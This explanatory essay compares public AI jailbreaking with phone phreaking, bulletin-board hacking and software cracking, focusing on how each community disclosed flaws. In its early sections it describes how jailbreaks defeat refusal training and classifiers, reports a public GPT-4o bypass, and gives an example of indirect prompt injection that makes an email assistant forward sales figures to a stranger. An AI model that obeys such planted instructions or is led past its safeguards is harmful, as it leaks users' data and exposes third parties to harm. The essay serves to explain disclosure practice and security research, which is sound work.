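# Public AI jailbreaking compared with earlier hacker communities and their disclosure norms

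## Jailbreaks, exploits and the ways of disclosing them

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its developer's safeguards. Since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, thousands of people have looked for jailbreaks and many have published what they found. Outsiders had already spent decades finding and sharing flaws in other people's systems, including phone phreaks (hobbyists who tricked the telephone network), software crackers, iPhone owners and security researchers. After long disputes, the security researchers developed rough norms about when the finder of a flaw should tell the company and when to tell the public. Two episodes, one from ordinary software and one from AI, show how much disclosure practices can differ.

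On 29 November 2025 Lachlan Davidson, a security researcher, reported a flaw in React, a widely used free library for building websites. He reported it through Meta's bug bounty, a programme that pays people for reporting flaws to the company. The flaw let a stranger run code on an affected server without logging in. According to the timeline in React (2025), Meta's staff confirmed the report the next day. By 1 December there was a fix, and the React team began working with hosting companies and other software projects to test it and put temporary protections in place. On 3 December the team released the fix and announced the flaw, with a severity score of 10.0, the top of the scale. The announcement listed the versions to upgrade, but the team withheld further details of the attack until the fix had spread.

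OpenAI released a new model, GPT-4o, at about 10:30 am Pacific time on 13 May 2024. At 2:29 pm, before any fix existed, a person using the name Pliny the Prompter posted a short text on X that anyone could paste into ChatGPT to get past the model's restrictions. VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* (2024) reported that the text got ChatGPT to write explicit lyrics and attempt a diagnosis from X-ray images. According to the article, OpenAI later patched the loophole. Pliny disagreed in the interview, saying that no jailbreak of Pliny's had ever been "fully patched" and that a few retries or changed words brought an old one back. Someone who finds jailbreaks has some reason to boast, but whether they can be fully fixed matters a good deal.

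### What a jailbreak defeats

GPT-4o is a hosted model, which means it runs on the developer's computers and users reach it through a website, an app or another company's product. Developers protect hosted models in several layers. They train the model to refuse some requests, typically by having people rate its answers and rewarding the kind the raters prefer. They, or the companies that build on the model, also put a system prompt before the user's words. This prompt gives standing instructions about what the model is for and what it should avoid.

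Safety classifiers are separate AI systems that check a model's requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, relied on extra safeguards of this kind in June 2026, when it released two models with the same underlying capabilities. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with additional safeguards in high-risk fields and limited Claude Mythos 5 to approved users.

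The developer also sees the traffic of all its users, so it can warn or ban a person who keeps attacking the model and block a method once it starts to spread. Pliny told VentureBeat that providers had issued a "fair share of warnings" but never a ban.

None of this outer protection is secure once the model leaves the developer's computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the classifiers or monitoring. They can also retrain it to stop refusing. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists this method separately from jailbreaking in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

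NIST defines a jailbreak as "a direct prompting attack intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". "Direct" means that the attacker is the user. NIST sorts manual methods into two families. Some exploit competing objectives. A model is trained both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, and a prompt can bring these aims into conflict, for instance by asking the model to play a character. Other methods exploit the fact that safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than general training does. A model may understand a request in a rare language or an odd encoding but never have learned to refuse it. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that work across a wide range of harmful requests.

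A classifier may still block a prompt that gets past a model's refusal training. Pliny said that models with strict filters that delete the whole conversation were among the hardest to break. These layers also mean that a finder and a developer can disagree about whether the same output shows a jailbreak. When Pliny announced a bypass of Fable 5 shortly after its release, Anthropic replied that the posted examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safety systems.

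Software security has a more settled vocabulary. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its maker meant to prevent, and an exploit is a working method or program that uses the flaw. In React, the vulnerability was in how the library decoded incoming data, and the exploit was a specially built web request. The two are easy to separate, so the React team could announce the flaw without releasing the attack. In a jailbreak, the prompt is the exploit, and the vulnerability is some gap in training that nobody can point to in a line of code. Someone who finds a jailbreak can post a screenshot of the forbidden answer and withhold the prompt, but they have little besides the prompt to share if they want others to check the result.

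### Prompt injection

People often say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. Willison, the programmer who coined the term in September 2022, has tried to keep the two apart. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), a series of blog posts, explains that the name comes from SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Prompt injection works similarly against applications built on AI models. The application combines its builder's trusted instructions with text from elsewhere, and the model receives both as one stream, with no reliable way to tell which part to follow.

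Willison's example is an assistant that reads and sends its owner's email. A stranger emails the owner a message containing an instruction to find the latest sales figures and forward them to the stranger's address. If the assistant complies, the stranger has stolen data from someone who only asked for help with the inbox. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection because the attacker doesn't interact with the model directly, but plants text where the model will read it. In October 2025, OpenAI's head of information security, Dane Stuckey, used "prompt injection" in the same sense, for instructions that attackers hide in websites or emails.

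Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap. When a safeguard is only a line in the system prompt, a user who overrides that line has jailbroken the model through direct prompt injection. In typical cases, though, prompt injection harms the user, while in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and any harm falls on a third person or the developer's reputation. Willison wrote in March 2024 that the most common damage from jailbreaks was an embarrassing screenshot, and that no real crime committed with one had come to light. That was a fair assessment of the models of the time, but it fits less well with models like Fable 5, whose developer thinks some of its abilities need special safeguards.

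### Secrecy, full disclosure and coordinated disclosure

Someone who finds a flaw must decide whom to tell. Under secrecy, they tell nobody or only a small circle. A finder who enjoys using the flaw has good reason to keep it secret, since a repair would put an end to that, and so does one who plans to sell it. Vendors, the companies that make the flawed products, may also want silence because it spares them embarrassment. Some secure it with a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that forbids the finder to talk about the flaw. Meanwhile, users face a risk they do not know about. The size of that risk depends on rediscovery, the chance that someone else independently finds the same flaw, and a vendor that has not heard of the flaw cannot reduce the risk.

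Full disclosure means publishing all the details at once, whether or not a fix exists. Pliny's GPT-4o post is an example. The finder gets credit immediately and needs nobody's permission. Users learn that they are exposed, and careful ones can switch the product off, though few can repair it. The vendor gets no time to fix the flaw before attackers have a working method. Supporters of the practice want it that way, because a company can ignore a private report for a year but not a public one. Pliny made a milder version of the argument, that publishing jailbreaks is a public service: "in a way we're helping do their job for them."

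Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or an agreed date. The period of silence in between is called the embargo. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, describe this process as the established norm in software security, with a place in government rules for medical devices and critical infrastructure. They add that following it demonstrates good faith and helps finders avoid legal conflict. Vendors gain time and some control over the news. Users get the warning and the remedy together, but until then they are exposed for days or months without being told. The weakness is that the vendor decides how fast to work and has little reason to hurry if the embargo has no deadline.

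Coordinated disclosure does not stop attackers either, but it delays them. Davidson, who found the React flaw, recorded in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) that a real exploit was circulating about 30 hours after the announcement, and he released his own several hours later. Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) adds that on 5 December, two days after the announcement, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of those known to be exploited. Four days of private work therefore gave the owners of React servers a head start of perhaps a day, which helped only those who upgraded at once.

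The balance of these interests is different for a hosted AI model. Users can do little with a public warning, because the developer makes any change on its own computers and leaves them nothing to install. Many of them may like the jailbreak. The case for telling the developer first then depends on whether the developer can do anything useful with the time, and the evidence is discouraging. Cattell and colleagues note that repairing a model may mean retraining it, that a model's behaviour is probabilistic, with no clear line between exploited and not exploited, and that hosted versions change without users seeing it, so nobody can reproduce the problem afterwards.

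CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had already warned in an early analysis that repairs to machine-learning systems are often partial and costly, and concluded that disclosure should be aimed more at users and less exclusively at vendors. It also judged exploits against these systems too brittle to be much practical use, which is hard to reconcile with the GPT-4o jailbreak, since that worked by copy and paste.

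More recent tests also suggest that fixing a jailbreak often means blocking one prompt and waiting for the next. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with attacks that adapt to each defence. According to Willison's summary, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The figure does not carry over directly to commercial products, because developers of hosted models stack several defences and can add rapid response on top.

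### CVE numbers

Coordinated disclosure involves many people who have never met, and they use CVE numbers to be sure they are discussing the same flaw. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, an international catalogue that dates from 1999. Each number contains a year and then a serial number of at least four digits, as in CVE-2025-55182, the React flaw. According to the CVE Program's *About CVE Records*, the record for each number holds a brief description and references to reports and advisories.

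Organisations with authority over a particular range of products assign CVE numbers, and many of them are vendors numbering flaws in their own software. A finder who cannot reach the vendor can ask CERT/CC, a coordination centre founded in 1988, for help. The number only identifies the flaw, and severity scores come from a separate system. At a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), Ray Carney of the security company Tenable stressed that a record establishes that a vulnerability exists, not whether it should be dealt with first.

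Jailbreaks mostly fall outside the CVE catalogue. The CVE Program's *Terminology* requires a vulnerability to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component, which roughly means that someone can read, alter or disable something they should not. When a jailbreak gets a model to explain something its developer trained it not to explain, the model usually leaks nobody's data, and it keeps running. OpenAI (2025) explicitly excludes jailbreaks from its policy on CVE numbers and sends finders to other channels. It also generally does not reserve CVE numbers for ordinary security flaws on its own servers. The chip maker NVIDIA argues that a CVE should usually attach to the application or framework around a model rather than the model itself. Jailbreaks are also among the problems that AI companies' own disclosure policies seldom accept, according to *Measuring the Vulnerability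 Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025).

A typical jailbreak has no agreed name, no public list of affected versions and no recorded date of repair. Severity scales for jailbreaks appeared in 2026, after Claude Fable 5 was suspended. For most earlier jailbreaks, the record consists of posts, press reports and whatever the developer chose to disclose.

### Six questions for every case

Phone networks, copy-protected games, web servers and chatbots have little in common technically. The same six questions apply to all of them.

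- Who searched, and why? Motives affect whom a finder tells. Pliny spoke of an intense dislike of being told no and a conviction that content filters are largely futile, and was also doing paid red teaming, which is attacking a system with its owner's permission.
- How did the findings spread? A secret passed between friends reaches fewer attackers than a post on X, and reaches the vendor later.
- What did the vendor do? It might ignore the finder, repair the flaw, sue, pay or offer a job, and other finders watch which.
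- What did the law do? Pliny knew of no clear law on AI jailbreaking in 2024 and found it hard to say what exactly to be worried about.
- Could the vendor repair the flaw? An embargo makes most sense when a repair is coming at the end of it.
- What ended or changed the practice? It may have been a new machine, a prosecution, a payment scheme or plain loss of interest. For AI jailbreaking, which is still going on, the answer has to be a forecast.

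## Phone phreaks and hacker bulletin boards

The phone phreaks worked out how to control the long-distance telephone network from an ordinary handset. Most of the American network belonged to AT&T, a monopoly known as the Bell System or Ma Bell. In the 1950s AT&T was replacing its long-distance operators with automatic switches, which passed numbers to one another as musical tones. The tones travelled on the same line as the callers' voices, which is called in-band signalling, so anyone who could make the right sounds into a telephone could operate the switches.

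### How the tones worked

A steady tone of 2,600 hertz (cycles per second), about the pitch of a shrill whistle, marked a long-distance line as idle. Each digit was sent as two lower tones played together. *Secrets of the Little Blue Box*, an Esquire article (Rosenbaum, 1971), listed the tones for 5 as 900 and 1,300 hertz.

To make a free call, a phreak first dialled a toll-free number, such as a hotel chain's 800 line, and then played a 2,600-hertz tone. The switch at the far end responded as if the caller had hung up, and waited for a new number. The phreak could then play the tones for almost any telephone number in the world. The billing equipment registered only the original free call, according to Kleinfield's *Captain Crunch's secrets, or beating the phone system*, a New York Times report reprinted in April 1978.

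Most phreaks made the tones with a blue box, a home-made device with 12 or 13 buttons. According to *Fun with Dick and Jane*, an article by Gum and Oxford from about 1978 in the Bell System's staff magazine, the name came from the colour of the first one that Bell staff found, in 1961. A cassette recorder and a cheap electric organ also worked. A black box was fitted to the recipient's telephone and blocked the signal that someone had answered, so the caller paid nothing.

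The vulnerability that phreaks exploited was in the design of the telephone network, so AT&T could not repair it by changing one part. It resembles the mixing of instructions and content in an AI prompt. The website for *Exploding the Phone*, Phil Lapsley's history of the phreaks, calls it "a billion-dollar flaw".

Bell had also publicly explained how the system worked. Bruggeman (2026), in *Phreaking Politics in Modern America*, lists a 1950 magazine advertisement that compared long-distance dialling to playing a tune, and a film from the same year with the tones on its soundtrack. Bell's engineers then published the technical details in two Bell System Technical Journal articles, in November 1954 and November 1960. Bruggeman attributes this openness to Bell's monopoly, which left it with no competitors to fear. The engineers seem not to have thought of their own customers as a threat.

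One reader was a student whom Rosenbaum called Al Gilbertson. In 1968 he found the tone frequencies in an engineering library, ran back to his laboratory and had a working blue box about twelve hours later. He told Rosenbaum that Bell had since pulled the issue from library shelves, but by then phreaks were circulating the list, and one had recorded it on a talking book for the blind. Somebody else had built a blue box by 1961, when Bell found one, although Rosenbaum introduced Gilbertson as the device's creator.

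### Separate discoveries

Many people learned how the phone system worked without reading a journal. Joe Engressia, who was born blind and with perfect pitch, told Rosenbaum that when he was eight, he was whistling along to a recorded message when the line clicked off. He called the switch room to ask why. Mark Bernay, a pseudonym, began in Los Angeles with the less reliable equipment of a smaller company, General Telephone. According to an account of his early years on Exploding the Phone, he learned by trial and error to call parts of the city for free by timing his presses of the hook switch, and only later went to the engineering library at UCLA.

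In a 2013 interview with The Verge, *Their only crime was curiosity*, Lapsley said that by 1962 a few Harvard students understood the telephone network better than many telephone experts did ten years later. The earliest phreak he could trace was active in 1955, but he thought someone else might have started five years earlier.

These people did not all find the same trick, but so many independent discoveries suggest that AT&T could not have kept the network's weaknesses secret by silencing any one finder. Bernay, for example, used old technical journals to work out "loop-arounds", pairs of test numbers that let two callers talk to each other for free. Bernay then discovered that dozens of people were already using them, all friends of a reform school teenager who had found the loop-arounds first.

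Bernay then tried to spread the secret. From about 1966 he travelled up and down the West Coast, leaving stickers in phone books and outside schools. Each gave the number of a recording that explained loop-arounds. Hardly anyone called until two girls in Oregon tried the number and told their friends. A boy in Seattle passed the method to a blind friend, who taught it to others at a winter camp for blind children in Los Angeles. They took it home to towns all over the West, and a year later children at another camp, in Vermont, spread it along the East Coast.

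AT&T accidentally helped connect these groups. In 1968 the company exposed Engressia, then a student at the University of South Florida, for whistling free calls for other students. Newspapers across the country reported the story, and phreaks in Los Angeles, Seattle, Massachusetts and New York began to call him. Many had not known of one another, and he passed their numbers around. Within a year, Rosenbaum wrote, the scattered groups had become a national underground.

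Phone phreaks met on conference calls. The best known ran day and night for months through an unused test circuit in Vancouver, which phreaks reached by playing the code 2111. Experienced members connected beginners who had no equipment, and callers demonstrated new routes and traded methods. The calls also gave company to blind teenagers who were isolated at home or at school. The conference ended on 1 April 1971 because the Vancouver exchange replaced the old machinery, not because anyone was prosecuted.

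### Explorers and sellers

Rosenbaum's phreaks mostly described free calls as a side benefit. John Draper, an engineer known as Captain Crunch, sent his voice around the world to a second telephone beside him and said only "Hello test one two three". In a much earlier case described in Exploding the Phone's *Extra Goodies*, a young man who was caught had to repay $276. His friend insisted decades later that they had been trying to understand the system, not to steal from it.

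The phreaks had some unwritten rules about harm. Draper told Rosenbaum that three people could tie up every long-distance line in the country, but refused to explain how and warned him to keep such information away from political radicals. Alongside Gum and Oxford's article, the Bell magazine ran an interview with an unnamed phreak whose biography matches Draper's. He said that he made his calls late at night to avoid occupying busy lines. A Bell security official had testified that customers were billed for phreaks' calls, but the phreak denied that phreaks billed innocent people.

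Other people had financial motives. Gilbertson sold blue boxes for $1,500 each and agreed to supply 1,000 of them to a Las Vegas gambling syndicate for $300 each, until legal trouble stopped the deal. Gamblers liked the devices because they left no record of a call. By 1978 AT&T had questioned 653 blue-box users over several years, and Kleinfield reported that nearly half were businessmen, with criminals the next largest group.

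The two kinds of phreak partly overlapped, though. Many of the explorers earned pocket money by connecting relatives to soldiers in Vietnam at $5 an hour. Rosenbaum presented Engressia as the purest enthusiast, but according to CounterPunch's *Blind Whistling Phreaks and the FBI's Historical Reliance on Phone Tap Criminality* (2008), a 1969 report in FBI files records a Canadian operator's complaint that Engressia sold calls for $1 each.

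Some phreaks wanted to help AT&T repair its network, but the company did not want their help. Engressia regularly called switching offices to report faults, and in 1971 he told one about a group of defective long-distance lines. A suspicious employee passed his name to the security department, which noticed that he had never been billed for a long-distance call. An agent posing as a trainee befriended him on a tour of an exchange and asked about blue boxes. The company tapped his line, and Memphis police arrested him and took all his equipment, including a toy telephone. The judge gave him two suspended 30-day sentences on condition that he never play with telephones again.

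Engressia later gave Kleinfield a different account, saying he had tipped off the company himself because he hoped an arrest would get him a job. He had four job offers within a week of his conviction, according to Exploding the Phone, and a small independent company in Tennessee hired him. The Tennessee company's president remarked that a firm that had spent billions on a foolproof system probably would not want to hear about it from a school kid. A Bell company hired Engressia in 1977.

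Bernay had much the same experience with computers. He wrote a program that read every user's password on a large shared machine, told the managers in anonymous notes, and designed a second program that would have stopped the first. The managers occasionally changed the passwords but never replied. When they identified him, their security staff recommended hiring him to look for more flaws, but senior management fired him. His notes were taunts as much as reports, so the managers had some reason to be alarmed. But neither they nor AT&T offered any respectable way to report a flaw, so people who found one and wanted credit could turn only to other phreaks.

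### Esquire, YIPL and Ramparts

Rosenbaum's article, published in October 1971, explained the principle of the tones, printed some of the frequencies and made Draper famous. Steve Wozniak read it and started building blue boxes with Steve Jobs. Their sales of the boxes raised about $6,000, and the two later founded Apple. Abbie Hoffman, a leader of the radical Youth International Party, or Yippies, also read the article. Bruggeman found his copy, on which Hoffman had written that the device must become part of the revolutionary arsenal, which was more or less what Draper had feared.

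In June 1971 Hoffman and Alan Fierstein, an engineering student who wrote as Al Bell, had already started a newsletter for this purpose, the Youth International Party Line, or YIPL. It was an early case of full disclosure. Over the years it printed hundreds of diagrams, parts lists and instructions, including a circuit for a blue box in August 1972, and its editors urged readers to copy and pass on every issue. They objected to AT&T as a monopoly and a military contractor, and to the federal tax on telephone bills, which helped pay for the war in Vietnam. The newsletter changed its name to TAP in 1973, and its editors later claimed that it had no politics, only technical information.

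Ramparts, a left-wing magazine in San Francisco, tried something similar in June 1972 with the article "Regulating the Phone Company in Your Home". Bruggeman describes it as a guide to the blue box, but the device Fierstein later attributed to it was a black box, which let people receive calls at no cost to the caller. California law already prohibited giving out plans for devices that avoided telephone charges. Under pressure from the phone company, Ramparts withdrew the issue from sale.

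The withdrawal hurt the magazine more than it protected the phone network. In January 1973, Fierstein appeared on NPR (1973) under the name Al Bell. He complained that the article had "been suppressed" and then described an improved version, which he said needed a screwdriver and two parts and was easy enough for a child.

### Surveillance, prosecution and repair

AT&T's first large response was a secret project named Greenstar, in which the company connected automatic equipment to its long-distance lines to look for suspicious tones. Its managers wanted to know how many people were cheating before they spent perhaps a billion dollars on repairs. The project began between 1962 and 1965, depending on the account, and ran until 1970. According to Exploding the Phone, the equipment tapped some 33 million calls and recorded about 1.5 million of them.

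The public learned of the monitoring only in 1975. *Sunday February 2, 1975* (1975), Ultimate70s' digest of that day's news, reports that AT&T acknowledged monitoring millions of calls to stop people cheating on charges. William Caming, AT&T's lawyer for privacy and fraud, had concluded that the programme was legal. Lapsley told The Verge that the company kept quiet because publicity would have spoiled its statistics or taught phreaks to avoid detection. This may be true, but the secrecy also prevented the customers on those 33 million calls from objecting. Gum and Oxford told Bell employees that privacy had been a "prime consideration" and gave no figures.

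Greenstar led to prosecutions, many of people connected with organised crime. Federal prosecutors used the wire fraud law, which carried a maximum penalty of five years in prison, a $1,000 fine or both. That law did not forbid owning a blue box, so they had to show that a particular person had used one.

Testimony from the mid-1970s, reprinted in Full Disclosure's *Death of the Blue Box* (1991), shows how much work it took to catch people using blue boxes. In 1973 a phone company in Las Vegas gave the FBI about 32 suspicious numbers. Technicians watched each line while agents waited nearby with a search warrant, ready to enter as soon as someone used a box. Five cases led to indictments. Prosecutors declined seven others, including one against a man who had built a box two and a half feet long so that his wife could call her mother in Miami once a week. The FBI agent in charge thought the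 method would be almost impossible in a big city. Caming said that AT&T had been involved in roughly 1,000 cases in a decade.

Arrests and convictions rose later. Gum and Oxford reported 160 arrests and 144 convictions for using blue and black boxes in 1976. Kleinfield reported 1,093 arrests and 879 convictions for 1977, but those figures cover every kind of toll fraud, including the use of false credit card numbers. AT&T estimated that it lost about $27 million to toll fraud that year, or 0.15% of its $18 billion in long-distance revenue. It could prove only about $1 million a year in losses to electronic devices, although it suspected many times more. Phreaks attracted most of the attention, but people who lied to operators about who was paying may well have cost the company more.

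Punishments varied. Draper's first conviction, in 1972, was a felony with a $1,000 fine, for what Lapsley said was a three-minute call to Australia. Later convictions sent him to jail. Prosecuting the phreak in the Bell magazine was a mistake if the aim was to keep methods secret. He said he had been "very tight-lipped" before his arrest but had nothing left to protect afterwards, so he began helping TAP. He wanted the information spread widely so that the authorities would put less pressure on any one person.

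States also passed their own laws, and by 1978 possession of a toll-fraud device was illegal in 35 of them. Laws against publishing plans were less uniform, and the same phreak pointed out that TAP could legally print instructions in New York. Telephone company witnesses asked for a federal law making it a crime to publish plans or instructions for a device if the publisher had reason to know that people would use it to avoid charges. Someone raised the constitutional right to free speech, but the hearing ran out of time to discuss it. The version that Gum and Oxford described a few years later covered making, owning, selling and advertising the devices.

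Meanwhile AT&T improved its detection, and in 1974 it began installing computerised billing equipment that could pick out some fraudulent calls. New York Telephone installed newer equipment in the summer of 1977 and had found about 35 blue boxes by the following spring. In 1976 AT&T began a permanent fix by moving its control signals to a separate channel that callers could not reach. Switches on the new system would not respond if a phreak whistled 2,600 hertz down the line. Kleinfield reported that the change would reach much of the country by 1981, about twenty years after Bell's staff found the first blue box.

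The separate signalling channel best explains the end of the blue box. Full Disclosure, a newsletter critical of government surveillance, argued that the proposed federal law became irrelevant once the industry had "plugged the technological holes", and the dates support this. AT&T described 1977 as a record year for toll fraud, after more than a decade of secret monitoring and prosecutions. Arrests could not remove the flaw, which anyone could rediscover with a whistle, but they did discourage people. Bruggeman counts a steady run of wire fraud cases among the reasons for the decline, along with the break-up of the Bell System in 1984.

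Phreaking itself outlived the blue box. Bruggeman also points out that computers drew many phreaks away, and computers were reachable by telephone.

### Bulletin boards and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

A bulletin board was a personal computer that people could dial into over a telephone line, using their own computers, to read messages, leave replies and copy files. Two hobbyists set up the first one in 1978, according to the chronology in *The Hacker Crackdown* (Sterling, 1992). Conference calls had helped only the people on the line at the time, and newsletters took weeks to arrive, but a file on a board stayed there for anyone to copy to other boards.

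In recollections on Exploit-DB, a site that collects exploits and hacking texts, one phreak describes how he started. A friend from one board gave him the numbers of three more boards and his first code, which let him charge long-distance calls to someone else's account. Before long he was visiting at least one board in almost every area code. Stolen codes had replaced tones. They required much less skill, and somebody else usually got the bill, a practice the older phreaks had at least claimed to disapprove of.

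TAP closed in 1984, having published little about computers. That year Eric Corley started *2600: The Hacker Quarterly*, named after the 2600-hertz tone. Phrack, a free electronic newsletter whose name combined "phreak" and "hack", followed in 1985 and spread across bulletin boards. Police also read the boards, and set up their first decoy boards that year.

Congress had become interested in hacking by 1983. In the early 1980s the FBI had raided the 414s, a group of young people from Milwaukee who dialled into institutions' computers. The 1983 film *WarGames* showed a teenager nearly starting a nuclear war by modem, and a House committee cited it in a report on a computer crime bill. In October 1983 a Senate subcommittee heard testimony from Susan Headley, one of the few well-known women among the phreaks.

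The result was the first federal law on computer crime, part of the Comprehensive Crime Control Act of 1984. It protected a narrow set of targets, mainly classified information, financial records and government computers, and gave the Secret Service authority to investigate computer fraud. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 added offences for computer fraud, damaging data and trafficking in passwords. Both laws relied on the phrase "without authorization", which Congress left undefined and courts did not substantially narrow until decades later. The prosecutors in Las Vegas had needed to prove that someone cheated a company out of money, but now getting into some computers without permission was itself a crime. The law made no exception for a person who only wanted to look around or report a flaw.

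### The raids of 1990 and the Neidorf trial

On 15 January 1990, AT&T's long-distance network failed for nine hours. Sixty thousand people lost their service completely, and about 70 million calls did not go through. AT&T's engineers traced the failure to an error in the company's own software and said so publicly. Sterling argues that many investigators did not believe them, because they had expected an attack on the telephone system for years and the failure looked like one.

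Three days later agents raided Craig Neidorf, a 20-year-old University of Missouri student who edited Phrack under the name Knight Lightning. They were interested in a document about the 911 emergency service. In September 1988 an intruder calling himself Prophet had copied it from a computer at BellSouth, a regional phone company. He sent it to Neidorf the following January, and Neidorf published an edited version in Phrack on 25 February 1989.

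Sterling's chronology makes it hard to believe that the companies thought the document very dangerous. AT&T's security staff knew about the intrusion in September 1988, and security staff at Bellcore, the research company that the regional phone companies shared, knew in October. Phrack had not printed any of the document by then and would not for months. Agents came for Neidorf nearly eleven months after he published it.

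More raids followed. On 1 March agents searched Steve Jackson Games, a publisher of role-playing games in Austin, Texas. In May the Secret Service and Arizona investigators carried out Operation Sundevil, a series of searches in twelve cities.

Neidorf had not broken into BellSouth's computer. Prosecutors charged him with wire fraud and with moving stolen property across state lines, a charge that required the property to be worth at least $5,000. BellSouth valued the document, a few pages of administrative text, at about $79,000. That figure included the full price of the computer, printer and software its staff had used to write it.

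The trial opened in Chicago on 24 July 1990. The prosecution presented the document as a closely guarded secret that could help hackers disrupt emergency calls. Neidorf's lawyer, Sheldon Zenner, then showed a phone company witness that anyone could order similar information from Bellcore by telephone for about $13. This showed that the document was neither secret nor valuable, and the government dropped the case on 27 July.

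Neidorf was free but faced legal costs of about $100,000. Prophet and two other intruders from Georgia had pleaded guilty and later went to prison. The intruders and the publisher fared differently because of the evidence. Since the prosecution dropped its case against Neidorf, no court decided whether a publisher could go to prison for printing a stolen technical document that really was secret.

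In June 1990, in response to the raids, John Perry Barlow and Mitch Kapor set up the Electronic Frontier Foundation to defend civil liberties on computer networks. Kapor had founded the software company Lotus. Barlow was a rancher and lyricist for the Grateful Dead, and an FBI agent had interviewed him in May about stolen Apple software. The foundation supported Neidorf's defence with arguments about freedom of the press. In May 1991 it joined Steve Jackson in suing the officials behind the search of his company, and two years later a federal judge awarded the company damages.

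## Breaking copy protection and iPhone locks

The prosecutors who charged Craig Neidorf treated a copied document as stolen goods, although BellSouth still had the original. Software crackers raised the same problem on a far larger scale. They removed the copy protection from commercial programs, mostly games, and shared the cracked copies, but the publishers still had their originals. Congress did not pass laws that fitted this behaviour until the late 1990s. Those laws also applied to people who wanted to study digital locks or run their own software on machines they had bought.

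### Cracking groups

Mass copying of software began with the Apple II, a home computer introduced in 1977. To prevent copying, a publisher might put irregularities on a disk that ordinary copying programs could not reproduce, and have the game check for them before running. A cracker read through the machine code, found the check and removed it, then usually signed the title screen. *Crack Intros* (Reunanen, Wasiak and Botz, 2015) examined 50 of these Apple II screens and found credits on every one.

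By about 1983, groups in West Germany and the Netherlands were cracking games for the Commodore 64. They soon moved their signatures into crack intros, short animated sequences with music that played before the game. In a sample of 100 intros from the mid- and late 1980s, Reunanen and colleagues found credits in 89 and greetings to other groups in 64. Eight of the greetings were ranking lists.

Some Apple II crack screens already credited different people with the crack, the distribution and the screen itself. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Illegal “warez” organizations and Internet piracy* describes how this division of labor had become a four-stage production line by the early 2000s. (Warez, from "software", was the crackers' word for pirated programs.) A supplier, often an employee of the software company, uploaded a new program to the group's private server. A cracker removed the protection.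 A tester made sure the program still worked and packed it into smaller files, and couriers copied it to sites around the world. The process could take a few hours, and most new games were available before or within a day of going on sale. The department estimated that eight to ten groups produced most of the pirated software on the internet.

Speed mattered because only the first group to release a program got the credit. According to GamesRadar's *Let's get cracking*, European crackers of the Commodore era could spend a day on a game because they sent disks by post, while Americans used bulletin boards and had to hurry in case a rival uploaded first. This haste led to shortcuts, and a European crackers' magazine complained in 1988 that Americans just put their own intros on other people's work. It made fun of one group that had done this to *The Bard's Tale III* and broken the game.

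The groups eventually wrote down their rules. Eve (2021), in *warez*, a book based largely on the groups' own text files, describes a system that resembles a small legal code. Before a release, a group searched a database to check that no one had already released the same work. If a release was a duplicate or badly made, site staff "nuked" it, marking it as bad and deducting download credit from the uploader. Serious offenders, a category that included police officers, were banned for life. In 2016, 35 groups signed one set of rules for music files, which distinguished between what a release must, should and may contain. Opponents circulated a reply calling it a dictatorship.

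Couriers had league tables too, in which they earned points each week for the volume they moved, with more points for sites where competition was harder. Many sites banned software that automated the work, and their operators caught offenders by announcing fake releases with names any human would recognise as a trap.

Money doesn't easily explain all this effort. Eve argues that members of the top groups cared little about the pirated material and a great deal about their reputations. The Justice Department also listed reputation among the motives, along with the thrill of secrecy, but thought the main attraction was nearly unlimited free software. Reputation and free software are hard to separate as motives, because a member's standing earned access to the big archives. Still, someone who only wanted free games could have waited a few days for copies to reach ordinary users, without joining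 a group or risking prison.

Albert (2020), in *New Scenes, New Markets*, found that the crackers had a taboo against selling to one another, but several groups sold monthly subscriptions to outsiders through classified advertisements. They seldom did so under their cracking names, and the income mostly paid for their other activities.

Albert also found that crackers hid their techniques from rivals and the public. This secrecy suited people who wanted to stay ahead of their competitors. A cracked game could reach thousands of sites in hours, but its users learned nothing from it about how to crack the next one. The phone phreaks of TAP, by contrast, had printed the method for anyone who wanted to build the device.

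### LaMacchia, the No Electronic Theft Act and the raids of 2001

For most of the 1980s, crackers in much of Europe broke no law, since the European Community did not require its members to protect software by copyright until 1993. American law protected software, but infringement was a crime only if done for commercial advantage or private financial gain, which excluded people who gave programs away.

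David LaMacchia, a 21-year-old student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was one of them. He ran a bulletin board called Cynosure on the university's network, where users uploaded programs such as Excel 5.0 and *SimCity 2000* for others to download. Federal prosecutors put the losses at more than $1 million but did not allege that LaMacchia had gained anything. In April 1994, they therefore charged him with conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which did not require profit.

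Judge Richard Stearns dismissed the charge that December. His opinion, *U.S. v. LaMacchia* (1994), relied on a 1985 Supreme Court decision about a man who sold bootleg Elvis Presley records. That Court had held that infringing a copyright was not the same as stealing goods, and that Congress had chosen its criminal penalties for copyright with care. Stearns would not let prosecutors avoid those choices by using a fraud law. He thought large-scale copying like LaMacchia's should probably be a crime even without a profit motive, but that Congress had to make it one. The government did not appeal, according to *U.S. Attorney Won't Appeal Computer Piracy Decision*, Pravda's article in Harvard's student newspaper.

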